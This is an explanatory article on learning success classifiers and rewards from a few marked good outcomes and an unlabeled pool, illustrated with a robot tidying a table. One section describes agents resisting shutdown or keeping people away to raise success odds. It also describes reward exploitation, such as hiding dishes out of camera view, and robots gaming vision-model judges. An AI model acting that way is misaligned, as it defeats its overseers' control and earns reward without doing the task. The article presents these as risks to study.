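# Learning what to aim for from a few clearly good outcomes and many unlabeled ones

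## The problem: a few outcomes marked good, the rest unjudged

Anyone who trains a machine-learning system has to specify what people want, often with a formula or a large set of cases that people have sorted into right and wrong. Sometimes people can offer only a handful of outcomes that they confirm as good and a much larger collection that nobody has judged. Each confirmed outcome is a marked example, which researchers also call a positive or a success example. The unjudged outcomes form the unlabeled pool, an unknown mixture of good and bad.

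Statisticians call learning from such data positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. It means training a model to tell good from bad using examples marked good and an unlabeled pool, but no confirmed bad examples. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020), a survey of the field, gives medical records as a typical source of such data. The records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it, since the disease often goes undetected.

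Roboticists work with the same kind of data when they want a machine to bring about a good outcome, not just recognize one. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) call this example-based control. The agent is trained from examples of finished tasks, without a formula for success or recordings of anyone doing the work. The person supplying the examples answers one question, "What would the world look like if the task were solved?"

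### A table to tidy

Suppose a robot arm must tidy a table that holds a plate, a cup, a knife and a fork. A person has marked 10 photographs of tidy tables as good. The robot's camera has recorded another 1,000 frames that nobody has labeled, and 200 of them show a tidy table. The class prior, written α, is the share of the unlabeled frames that are good. Here α is 0.2, but the person doesn't know this value and so can't give it to the robot.

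An unlabeled frame may be tidy or untidy. A programmer who treats all 1,000 frames as untidy mislabels 200 tidy ones, twenty for every frame correctly marked tidy. PU methods correct for these unmarked tidy frames with a formula that uses α.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives standard definitions of most of the robot-learning terms needed here. A state is the situation at one moment, including where each object lies and what the gripper holds. A camera frame may show only part of it. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from the state. A reward is a number the robot receives at each step, and it defines the robot's goal. A value function gives the total reward the robot can expect to collect from a state onward. Reward and value can differ sharply. When the gripper is holding the fork just above its place, the robot receives no reward because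 the table isn't tidy yet, but the value of that state is high because one more movement will finish the job. In reinforcement learning, the robot improves its policy by trial and error to collect more reward.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, here tidy and untidy, usually by giving each input a score between 0 and 1. A success classifier scores how likely a state is to be a good outcome. An engineer can use that score as the robot's reward, so ten photographs can guide what the arm learns to do.

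A reward for tidiness is hard to write by hand because people grasp the concept readily but struggle to put it into rules, as Xu and Hsu observed in *Tidy Up the Table* (2023). In *TidyFlow*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a tidiness formula with six components, such as alignment, compactness and the grouping of related objects, and fixed it before asking people for their opinion. The formula's scores matched the judgments of 47 respondents about which of two layouts was tidier in 73% of pairs. On alignment alone the agreement was 87.5%, and on centering it was 50%, no better than chance. The formula captures part of what people mean by tidiness, but a robot that maximized the score would be working partly toward an arrangement that people had not asked for.

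### Why people mark only the good outcomes

A person who can recognize a tidy table may still not label a few hundred untidy ones, partly because tables can be untidy in so many ways. The cutlery may be scattered, the cup may have tipped over, the plate may hang over the edge, or someone may have left a bicycle chain on the table. Bekker and Davis report the same difficulty with satellite images, where an analyst can point to examples of the land type of interest but finds everything else too diverse to label.

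In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods for judging robot behavior automatically, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a model trained to judge success can reject only the kinds of failed outcome that its negative examples cover. For example, a classifier whose negative examples were fifty photographs of scattered cutlery would not learn much about spilled coffee.

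People also disagree about borderline cases. For *Housekeep* (2022), a simulated house-tidying task, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues asked 372 people where household objects belong. Ten people judged each pairing of an object with a room, sorting the available surfaces into correct, misplaced and implausible. The researchers kept the eight judgments that agreed best, but for about 90% of the data, agreement was still only "fair to moderate" on a standard scale that corrects for chance. Agreement was higher for tools and stationery, and low for fruit, medicines and packaged food, which different households keep in different places. Kant and colleagues counted an object as correctly placed if more than half of the judges said so. This majority rule is reasonable for a benchmark, but it may be wrong for a household in the minority.

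Even one person is not entirely consistent. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) collected 432 arrangements from 72 people, six from each person in the same environment, and found variation within a single person's arrangements as well as between people. Someone who is sure about ten photographs may well hesitate over another in which a cup is slightly out of line, and leave that photograph unmarked. Bekker and Davis describe a common pattern in which good cases that resemble bad ones are less likely to be marked, just as doctors more often miss a disease with few symptoms. The ten photographs therefore probably show unmistakably tidy tables, while the doubtful ones stay in the pool.

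Finally, some outcomes cannot be judged from what is visible. An overhead camera does not show whether the knife under the napkin is clean. A careful person would decline to judge that frame, but automatic judges tend to answer anyway. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none signaled when the view needed to judge the outcome was missing. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) compared judges on 180 robot attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, with equal numbers of successes, partial successes and failures. Two reward models that relied on a single camera view scored below 40%, mainly because they lost track of hidden objects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest general models in that comparison, reached about 83% but often mistook near-misses for successes. Having a model label the remaining 1,000 frames therefore does not solve the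 problem, because its mistakes fall on the hidden and borderline scenes that a person would have left unmarked.

### What other kinds of supervision add

Marked outcomes are cheap, and they leave out a good deal that other data would supply. A common way to compare types of feedback comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. If the person chooses option *c* from the set *C*, the model assumes that the probability of that choice is

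P(*c*) = exp(β·r(*c*)) / Σ exp(β·r(*c′*)), summed over all *c′* in *C*,

where r is the reward the person has in mind and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1 and two layouts worth 2 and 0, the person picks the better one about 88% of the time. The learner works backward, from the choice to the rewards that would make it likely. What it can infer depends on the options that the person turned down.

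A full demonstration records the entire job, from reaching and grasping to lifting and placing. It shows a route to the goal, and it is also evidence about the countless other ways the person could have moved. Marked outcomes don't show a route. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) gives the example of a loaded dishwasher, which carries no information about the long series of actions that filled it. A robot given ten photographs of the result must find the way by itself, which can take a lot of practice. But a demonstration requires someone who is able to give it. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a person with two arms can prepare success examples for a robot with one, or find them on the internet. A robot that learns from finished examples also avoids copying a demonstrator's clumsy route.

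In a pairwise preference, a person sees two outcomes or two stretches of behavior and picks the better one. Preferences can rank two messy tables, which lets the robot tell when it is making progress, and they can also rank two tidy ones. Ten marks give no ranking among the marked tables or among the rest, but each mark does show that a table is acceptable. A preference need not reveal whether either option is acceptable. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a person compares a path over the rug with one around it, and both end at the goal, the choice gives information about the rug but not about the goal.

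With a single goal state, the person gives the robot one photograph and asks for exactly that arrangement. The robot can check its work against the photograph and doesn't have to guess what several examples have in common. But the same objects can be tidy in more than one way. In *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025) show two tidy layouts of the same four objects, one with the fork to the left of the plate and the knife to the right, the other with both on the left. They collected up to 16 such patterns for one set of objects. A goal photograph rules out all but one of them, and someone has to arrange the objects before taking it. In *Knolling Bot*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a real arm on many well-organized layouts for a similar reason, since preset positions would not carry over to new objects or to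 other people's preferences. A single goal is the special case of example-based control with one marked example.

In fully labeled data, every outcome has a label, including the bad ones. Kee and colleagues produced 224,225 scored scenes in simulation. They started from tidy tables, scattered the objects one at a time, and gave the five scenes in each sequence scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This makes bad examples easy to produce, but they are all bad in the same way, with objects moved to random places. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead labels every robot attempt as a success or failure at the end, and defines the reward at each earlier moment as the probability that the attempt will succeed, given what has happened so far.

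The marked outcomes alone don't determine such a probability, because they leave out the failures. Suppose six of the ten photographs show the cutlery on either side of the plate and four show it together on the left. If the person tried the first layout 60 times and the second 4 times, and marked every success, the first worked 10% of the time and the second always worked. If they tried the first 6 times and the second 40 times, the success rates are reversed, but the photographs are the same. Eysenbach and colleagues give a practical example in which a person usually puts things away on an eye-level shelf while the robot mostly uses the bottom one. A learner that assumes the person and the robot visit the shelves equally often will conclude that high shelves are more satisfactory, when the person only found them convenient.

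The formula of Jeon and colleagues also requires the set of options the person chose from, which nobody has recorded for a mark. The person may have searched through hundreds of frames and kept the best ten, or may have photographed the table on ten pleasant evenings and never seen the other frames. The absence of a mark is mild evidence against a frame only in the first case.

### Three questions about the resulting agent

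A robot trained on the ten photographs may classify new photographs well and still behave badly, because its actions change which states it encounters. Three questions apply to any agent trained this way.

A satisficing agent accepts a good enough outcome instead of searching for the highest possible score. Suppose the robot has cleared the table, and there is a 99.9% chance that the table will still be tidy at dinner. The robot could raise that chance by keeping everyone out of the dining room. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, makes this point with a sandwich-making robot. Making the sandwich in the ordinary way succeeds 99.9% of the time, and preventing people from switching the robot off might raise that to 99.9999%. Even a classifier that recognized sandwiches or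 tidy tables perfectly would not remove the incentive to take such steps.

The robot may pursue the wrong feature. Perhaps the person always tidied up in the evening, so a lamp is on in all ten photographs. The robot then learns to switch on the lamp, does so quickly and reliably, and leaves the dishes where they are. This is misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues something that went with success in training but was not what people wanted. MIRI's example is a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs, and has no basis for deciding whether a wild cat is a cat. One marked photograph taken at noon might correct the robot's mistake, but more evening photographs would not.

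The robot may exploit unlabeled states, reaching ones that the learned objective scores highly although the task is not done. For example, it might push the plate, the cup and the cutlery off the far edge of the table, where the camera cannot see them. The bare surface could get a high score although no marked photograph looks like it and nobody judged such a frame. Such exploitation already happens with much stronger judges than a classifier trained on ten pictures. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro quickly found behaviors that exploited the models' perception errors, earning high scores without completing the task. A classifier that accepts little beyond what the marked examples show, which MIRI calls a conservative concept, would be harder to exploit in this way, but it would also reject some tidy tables.

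## Training a classifier without any confirmed bad examples

The simplest way to train a success classifier from ten marked photographs and 1,000 unlabeled frames is to treat every unlabeled frame as showing an untidy table, then run any standard learning algorithm. The classifier will learn how likely a frame is to be marked, which differs from how likely it is to show a tidy table.

### Treating the whole pool as bad

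Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out how the two probabilities relate. They assumed that the person was equally likely to mark every good outcome, a condition they called selected completely at random (SCAR). Let c be the share of good outcomes that carry a mark. A frame x carries a mark only if it is good and the person also picked it, so

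P(marked | x) = c · P(good | x).

The table example has 210 tidy frames, ten of them marked, so c is 10/210, about 0.048. A classifier that perfectly estimated the probability that a frame is marked would give even a flawless table a score of 0.048, so with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it would reject every frame. Elkan and Noto's correction divides each score by c or, equivalently, lowers the cut-off to half of c, here 0.024.

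Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so the uncorrected classifier is enough if the robot only has to pick the tidiest of several frames. Bekker and Davis show that the order also stays the same when people mark clear cases more often than doubtful ones, because outcomes that are more likely to be good are then still more likely to be marked. The order can change when marking depends on something other than tidiness. Suppose the person marks 8% of the tidy tables seen by lamplight and 1% of those seen by day. A lamplit frame with a 50% chance of being tidy then has a 4% chance of being marked, while a daylit frame that is almost certainly tidy has about a 1% chance, so the classifier ranks the doubtful table higher.

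Even under SCAR, the ranking holds only if the classifier has learned the probabilities well. A neural network with many parameters can memorize the ten marked photographs and score all the others near zero, tidy or not. In *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using 1,000 marked images and treating the pool as bad. Good images that the network accepted made up only about 0.5% of the test set. The uncorrected cut-off may explain part of this failure, since it alone can make a classifier reject nearly everything.

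The correction requires a value for c, which Elkan and Noto estimate as the classifier's average score on marked examples held out of training. In a simulation with 500 good and 1,000 bad points, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193, when the true value was 0.2. The method assumes that the features of every marked example are enough to show for certain that it is good. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, call this assumption unrealistic. If the marked photographs, judging by their features, are on average only 90% likely to be tidy, the estimate of c is 10% too low and the corrected scores are 11% too high.

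Elkan and Noto also proposed a second method, which trains the classifier twice. The first run supplies a score g for each unlabeled frame, and the second run uses two copies of the frame, one labeled good with weight w and one labeled bad with weight 1 − w, where

w = ((1 − c)/c) · g/(1 − g).

For the tidy tables, (1 − c)/c is 20. A frame with a score of 0.01 therefore counts as about one-fifth good, and one with a score of 0.048 counts as entirely good.

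They tested both methods on a biological database with 2,453 marked protein records and 4,906 unlabeled ones. Earlier work by hand had found 348 good records among the unlabeled ones, so they could check the results. Dividing by c gave 94.97% accuracy, weighting gave 95.68%, and training with every true label gave 96.00%. Both methods lost little accuracy, but the task was made easier by the large share of good records that were marked, about 88%, compared with 5% of the tidy tables.

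### Counting mistakes on states that nobody has judged

A programmer also needs to know how often the classifier accepts an untidy table, but has no confirmed untidy tables to test it on. *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) showed that the programmer can estimate this rate from the pool if α is known.

Let A be the share of good states that the classifier accepts, F the share of bad states that it accepts (the false-positive rate), and Q the share of the pool that it accepts. The pool is a mixture of good and bad states in the proportions α and 1 − α, so

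Q = α·A + (1 − α)·F.

Moving the good states to the other side leaves the mistakes on bad states:

(1 − α)·F = Q − α·A.

The programmer can measure everything on the right except α. Q comes from running the classifier on the pool, and A from running it on marked examples, which represent all good states under SCAR. Adding the good states that the classifier wrongly rejects gives the total error:

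error = α·(1 − A) + Q − α·A.

Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of the marked photographs and 25% of the pool. With α = 0.2, the tidy photographs it accepts make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the pool, so the other 0.07 it accepts must be mistakes. Untidy photographs make up 0.8 of the pool, so the false-positive rate is 0.07 / 0.8 = 8.75%. In a pool of 1,000 photographs, the classifier accepts 180 tidy ones and 70 untidy ones. It also rejects 20 tidy ones, so it makes 90 mistakes in total.

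The estimated false-positive rate depends heavily on α. If the programmer wrongly sets α to 0.3, the accepted good frames alone should make up 0.27 of the pool, but the classifier accepted only 0.25 in total. The estimate is then −2.9%, which is impossible, so the programmer can at least tell that there is a mistake. With α set to 0.25, the estimate would be 3.3%, which is plausible but less than half the true rate, and the programmer could not detect the error from the calculation.

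Assuming the wrong α also distorts training. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that minimizing the estimated error gives missed good states a weight of 2α′ − α, where α′ is the assumed value and α is the true one. For the tidy tables, α is 0.2, so the correct weight is also 0.2. Assuming 0.3 doubles the weight to 0.4, which makes the classifier too lenient. If the assumed value is 0.1, the weight falls to zero, and rejecting everything minimizes the estimated error. The problem is milder when most of the pool is good. With a true α of 0.9 and an assumed value of 0.8, the weight falls only from 0.9 to 0.7.

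### What ten marked photographs can establish

There is as much reason to doubt the 90% figure as to doubt α. It has to be measured on marked photographs that the classifier did not see in training, because a network can memorize the ones it was trained on. Even if the person could spare ten photographs for the test, nine acceptances out of ten would be weak evidence. The table below gives the standard exact 95% confidence interval for A, and the false-positive rates that follow from it when α is 0.2 and the classifier accepts 25% of the pool.

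| Marked photographs tested | Accepted | Plausible share of tidy tables accepted | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55.5% to 99.7% | 6.3% to 17.4% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 7.5% to 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% to 91.8% | 8.3% to 9.3% |

At the unfavorable end of the first row, only 111 of the 250 accepted frames show a tidy table, so a robot that relied on the classifier's acceptances would be wrong more often than right. Splitting the ten photographs between training and testing adds to the uncertainty. If five are used for training and the classifier accepts all of the other five, the true acceptance rate could still be as low as 48%.

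### Why flexible networks push the estimate below zero

A learning algorithm improves a network through many small adjustments, and a count of mistakes usually does not change when an adjustment is small. Engineers therefore replace the count with a loss, a smooth penalty for scoring an example wrongly. The average loss that a classifier would incur on new data is its risk. Written with losses, the PU estimate has three parts:

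estimated risk = α · (loss on marked examples, treated as good) + (loss on the pool, treated as bad) − α · (loss on marked examples, treated as bad).

The last term cancels the penalty that the second one wrongly imposes on the good states in the pool.

The 2014 method merged the two terms for marked examples into one. This is valid only if the penalty for treating an example as good and the penalty for treating it as bad always add up to one, which isn't true of the common hinge loss. Du Plessis and colleagues tested the effect by separating handwritten zeros from sevens with 550 marked examples. At an α of 0.9, a loss with the required property gave an error of 1.8%. The hinge loss gave 9.9%, because its classifier accepted every digit. In 2015 the same group published the version with three separate terms, which works with any common loss. Kiryo and colleagues describe it as unbiased,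 meaning that its average over many samples equals the true risk.

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong for a particular network, especially one trained to make the estimate small. For example, a network that has memorized the ten marked photographs could accept only those and reject the whole pool. If each mistake counts as a loss of one, its loss is zero on the marked photographs treated as good and zero on the pool treated as bad. Its loss on the marked photographs treated as bad is one, which the formula multiplies by 0.2 and subtracts. The estimated risk is therefore −20%, but the network's actual error on the pool is 20%, because it rejects all 200 tidy frames there.

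The problem gets worse when the loss has no upper limit. The network can then raise its scores on the marked photographs indefinitely, which increases the subtracted term and can push the estimate toward minus infinity.

Kiryo and colleagues' remedy starts from the fact that the mistakes on bad states cannot be fewer than zero. They put a floor under that part of the estimate:

estimated risk = α · (loss on marked examples, treated as good) + max{0, (loss on the pool, treated as bad) − α · (loss on marked examples, treated as bad)}.

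The floor removes the reward for going below zero, but it does not by itself favor a good classifier, because the memorizing network and a perfect one now both have an estimated risk of zero. Much therefore depends on how training proceeds. Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm checks the difference inside the braces on each small batch of data. If the difference is above the floor, the algorithm takes an ordinary step to reduce the risk. If it is below, the algorithm takes a step that scores frames in the pool higher or marked examples lower, which raises the difference and interrupts memorization before it is complete.

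They demonstrated the effect by separating even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 marked even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. For comparison, they trained the same network on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labeled. The network had over 500 times as many parameters as there were labeled digits. With the unbiased estimate, the risk on the training data fell below zero, while the risk on new digits started low and ended above that of the fully labeled comparison. With the floor, the network finished with the lowest risk of the three on new digits.

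The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which one class is much rarer than the other, as is likely with a robot that seldom leaves the table tidy.

### What the error bounds promise

Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, derived a limit on how much worse the trained classifier can be than the best classifier of the same type. With n marked examples and m unlabeled ones, the excess risk is, with 95% probability, at most

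(K + 2.96) · (2α/√n + 1/√m),

where K grows with the flexibility of the classifier. The bound assumes SCAR and a correct α.

For ten marked photographs, 1,000 frames and an α of 0.2, the second bracket is 0.126 + 0.032 = 0.158. Even if K were zero, which no useful classifier achieves, the bound would allow an excess error of 47 percentage points. Rejecting every frame gives an error rate of only 20%, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. Even with infinitely many unlabeled frames, which would remove the 0.032, the bound would still be 37 points. The person would have to mark about 560 photographs to bring it down to five points, again assuming an infinite pool and K at zero.

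These numbers are guaranteed limits for any data that meets the assumptions, and actual errors are often far smaller. The formula is more useful for showing where additional effort would help most. The marked photographs contribute four times as much to the bound as the pool does, so forty more of them would lower the bound more than any number of new frames.

Niu and colleagues also compared PU learning with ordinary training on confirmed good and bad examples. With b confirmed bad examples, the PU bound is the tighter one when

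α/√n + 1/√m < (1 − α)/√b.

For the tidy tables, this holds as long as b is 71 or less. By this measure, 1,000 unjudged frames are about as useful as 71 confirmed untidy tables, sampled at random from all the untidy tables the robot might meet. But the comparison is between two upper limits, and the classifier with the lower limit may still make more mistakes.

The theory is less informative for large neural networks. The bound requires K to stay fixed as the data grow, and Kiryo and colleagues point out that the bound becomes trivial for a model flexible enough to fit anything. We therefore need experiments to find out how such networks perform.

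### Choosing a model without bad examples

Anyone who trains a network has to choose settings such as the learning rate and decide when to stop. The usual method is to try several versions and keep the one that does best on a labeled validation set. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many published positive-unlabeled (PU) methods were tuned this way, on validation sets that included confirmed bad examples. Someone who had such examples could have used them for training.

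One of the two substitutes they studied, proxy accuracy, is 2α times the share of marked examples that the classifier accepts, plus the share of the pool that it rejects. For the tidy-table classifier, this gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.11. Subtracting α leaves an accuracy of 0.91, which matches the 9% error worked out above. The subtraction lowers every version's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but the programmer still needs α to calculate the first term.

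Proxy AUC can be computed without knowing α. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Proxy AUC replaces the bad outcome with a random one from the pool. Because some of the pool is good, even a perfect classifier has a proxy AUC below 1. When α is 0.2, for example, the maximum is 0.9. Proxy AUC still ranks versions of the classifier correctly on average. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows more generally how to correct performance curves measured against a pool once α is known.

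Wang and colleagues used these measures to compare 17 algorithms on four datasets: two of photographs, one of handwritten digits, and one of printed letters. They defined the good class in two ways for each dataset, drew three random splits of the data, and tried ten random settings per split. On CIFAR-10, the algorithms had thousands of marked images.

No algorithm was the most accurate in every test. Dist-PU, which pushes the predicted share of good examples toward α, was the most accurate on CIFAR-10 when the good images were airplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. It reached 87.1% with proxy accuracy as the selection rule and a correction described below. When the good class was birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks, its accuracy fell to 72.6%, below the 77.2% that the much older unbiased estimator reached with the same correction.

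The choice of proxy also affected accuracy. In the first of these tests, a method called VPU reached 84.9% accuracy when the version was chosen by proxy accuracy, but 65.7% when it was chosen by proxy AUC. The versions chosen by proxy AUC ranked the images well, with a true AUC of 0.93, but put the cut-off in the wrong place. AUC measures only ranking, so it cannot detect that mistake, and a robot needs the cut-off to decide when to stop tidying.

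The PU risk formula assumes that the marked examples and the pool are separate samples, as they are for the tidy tables. In many experiments, researchers instead mark some of the good examples in a single collection and use the rest as the pool. If a person marked 100 of the 200 tidy frames in a collection of 1,000 and removed them, only 11% of the remaining 900 would be tidy. A method that still used 20% would subtract too much, and the error would grow with every additional mark. Wang and colleagues observed the resulting decline in performance in their experiments. Their correction puts the marked examples back into the pool when computing the pool's loss. On the first CIFAR-10 test, this raised the unbiased estimator's result from 80.2% to 85.9%. It improved most results, though Dist-PU became slightly worse in the second test. The issue hardly matters for very small sets of marks, since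 removing ten tidy frames from the 1,000 would only lower α from 20% to 19.2%.

*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from the same conference, reports 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight datasets, varying how many good examples were labeled and how biased their selection was. According to Wang and colleagues, it used true labels for validation, so someone without such labels may not be able to match its scores.

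### How close PU learning comes to full supervision

Zhao and colleagues argue that the main weakness of PU methods is the representation, the internal description of an image that a network uses to classify it. If tidy and untidy tables have similar representations, a better risk formula cannot separate them. Their method, NcPU, learns the representation and the labels together and needs neither α nor confirmed bad examples.

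NcPU learns its representation by pulling together the descriptions of images that the classifier currently places in the same class. Some of these pairs are wrong because the images belong to different classes, and the wrong pairs dominate training under the ordinary loss because their descriptions are far apart. If the similarity is 0.9 for a correct pair and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong pair has about five times the influence, measured by the squared gradient, which sets the size of each adjustment. NcPU takes the square root of the distance inside the loss, which reduces the wrong pair's influence to about half that of the correct one.

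NcPU starts by labeling every unlabeled image bad. It keeps that label as long as the classifier is confident enough. Otherwise, it assigns a label based on whether the image's description is closer to the typical good description or the typical bad one. It tracks this second label in the background so it can quickly correct an image wrongly labeled bad.

The table gives test accuracy on the four datasets for which Zhao and colleagues had a fully labeled comparison. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but more varied. ABCD and xBD contain aerial and satellite images of buildings after disasters, and their marked examples are damaged buildings.

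| Dataset | Marked examples | Pool treated as bad | Non-negative estimator | NcPU | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 60.5% | 87.3% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 50.4% | 72.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| ABCD | 300 | 55.7% | 87.7% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| xBD | 500 | 84.1% | 82.6% | 87.6% | 88.5% |

The accuracies for xBD are misleading because treating the pool as bad gives a higher accuracy than the non-negative estimator while missing most of the damaged buildings. The F1 score, which is high only when a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms, was 26% for the naive method and 60% for the non-negative estimator. NcPU reached 65% and training with full labels reached 73%, a much wider gap than the one in accuracy.

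Better representations account for much of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues added their representation loss to the non-negative estimator and supplied the true α, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 71.2% to 87.8%, almost as high as NcPU. On CIFAR-10 even the unbiased estimator, with no floor, reached 97.4%. Knowing the true α did not always help, since the plain non-negative estimator reached 83.3% on CIFAR-10 with the true α and 87.3% with an estimated one.

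The networks in the table that had every label were trained without the new representation loss, so the comparison favors NcPU. With that loss added, full supervision reached 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, NcPU made about twice as many mistakes as a network trained the same way with every label, even though NcPU had 1,000 marked images to learn from.

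## How common good outcomes are, and which ones get marked

Most of the corrections above require α, and the programmer cannot work it out from the number of marks. Suppose a person has marked 10 tidy frames. That is one in ten of them if the collection holds 100 tidy frames, and one in fifty if it holds 500. As Bekker and Davis point out, a missing mark can mean either that good outcomes are rare or that people marked few of them.

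Training will not recover the true α either. In *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) considered an algorithm that minimizes the PU risk over both the classifier and α. It ends up with α = 1 and a classifier that accepts everything. The risk is then zero, because the marked examples incur no loss as good examples and the other two terms of the formula cancel.

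### Why many values of α fit the same data

The pool is a mixture of two distributions:

pool = α · good + (1 − α) · bad.

Here "good" describes how often each kind of frame occurs among good states, and "bad" does the same for bad states. Under SCAR the marked photographs are a sample of the good distribution, and the unlabeled frames are a sample of the pool. Nobody has a sample of the bad distribution alone. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that α is therefore undetermined. As *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) sets out the argument, one can pick any δ between 0 and α and write the same pool as

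pool = (α − δ) · good + (1 − α + δ) · bad′,

where bad′ = ((1 − α) · bad + δ · good) / (1 − α + δ).

In the tidy-table example, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the first equation describes 200 tidy frames and 800 untidy ones. The second describes 100 tidy frames and 900 untidy ones, 100 of which look just like tidy tables. Both descriptions produce the same photographs, so collecting more photographs would not show which description is correct.

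A camera can easily produce such lookalikes. Suppose that in one eighth of the 800 untidy scenes the mess is on the floor, out of view, and that these 100 frames are distributed exactly like the tidy ones. The pool now contains 300 tidy-looking frames, and every α from 0 to 0.3 fits the data. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give a formula for the top of this range:

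largest consistent share = α + (1 − α) · β,

where β is the largest part of the bad distribution that could be a copy of the good one. Here that gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.3. A programmer who adopts this value counts the 100 lookalikes as good. The resulting classifier treats every tidy-looking frame as certainly tidy, although a third of them are not. A second camera pointed at the floor would solve the problem.

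### Conditions that settle the question

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a condition called irreducibility, under which the bad distribution cannot be written as a mixture that includes the good one. Then β is zero, and the largest consistent share is α itself. According to Yao and colleagues, all the popular estimators that make no assumption about the shape of the distributions target this largest share, explicitly or implicitly. The programmer has to assume irreducibility, because checking it would require a sample of bad states.

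The search relies on the fact that any group of frames, such as those that score above some cut-off, puts an upper limit on α. If a group contains 60% of the good frames, those frames alone make up 0.6 × α of the pool, so the whole group must make up at least that much. If the group makes up 12.6% of the pool, α can be at most 0.126 / 0.6 = 0.21. The largest consistent share is the lowest of these limits across all groups.

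An anchor set contains some good states and no bad ones, so its ceiling is exactly α. Irreducibility is weaker and only requires that the ceilings come as close to α as one likes. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centers, where the curve for the known class is at least as wide as the other. Suppose tidiness scores average 2 for tidy tables and 0 for untidy ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. An untidy table can get any score, so there is no anchor set. With α at 0.2, frames scoring above 2 give a ceiling of 0.236, and frames scoring above 3 give 0.207. Raising the cutoff brings the ceiling closer to α but leaves fewer tidy tables, since only 16% score above 3 and about 2% score above 4.

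Under irreducibility alone, estimates approach α as the data grow, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Yao and colleagues report that with an anchor set, the error shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample. If the pool stays at 1,000 frames, going from 10 marks to 1,000 reduces that expression by a factor of about six.

Bekker and Davis rank the usual conditions by strength. The strongest is that good and bad states do not overlap at all, which Elkan and Noto's estimate of c requires. The second is that a few attributes can pick out an anchor set, such as "fork left of the plate, nothing near the edge". The third is more general and allows any function to pick out the group. It was originally called separability, but Bekker and Davis prefer "positive function" because the first name suggests that the two classes separate completely. Irreducibility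 is the weakest of the four. For the tidy tables, complete separation fails if a table with a slightly crooked cup could count as either tidy or untidy. An anchor set requires only some arrangement so orderly that no untidy scene ever produces it, but even this condition fails if a scene with that arrangement can have mess hidden on the floor.

### Best Bin Estimation

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents an estimator that applies the ceiling to a single score for each frame. The programmer trains a classifier on part of the marked photographs and part of the pool to tell the two apart, then uses it to score the held-out rest. For every possible cut-off, the programmer divides the share of held-out pool frames that score above it by the share of held-out marked photographs that do.

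A high cut-off excludes more of the bad frames, but it also leaves few marked photographs to measure with. Garg and colleagues therefore add a margin of error to each ratio. At 90% confidence it is

(1/q) · (√(ln 40 / 2n) + √(ln 40 / 2m)),

where q is the share of marked photographs above the cut-off, n the number of held-out marks and m the number of held-out frames. They enlarge the margin slightly for technical reasons. The method selects the cut-off with the lowest total and returns the ratio there, without the margin. The table works through three cut-offs for a true α of 0.2 and 1,000 held-out frames.

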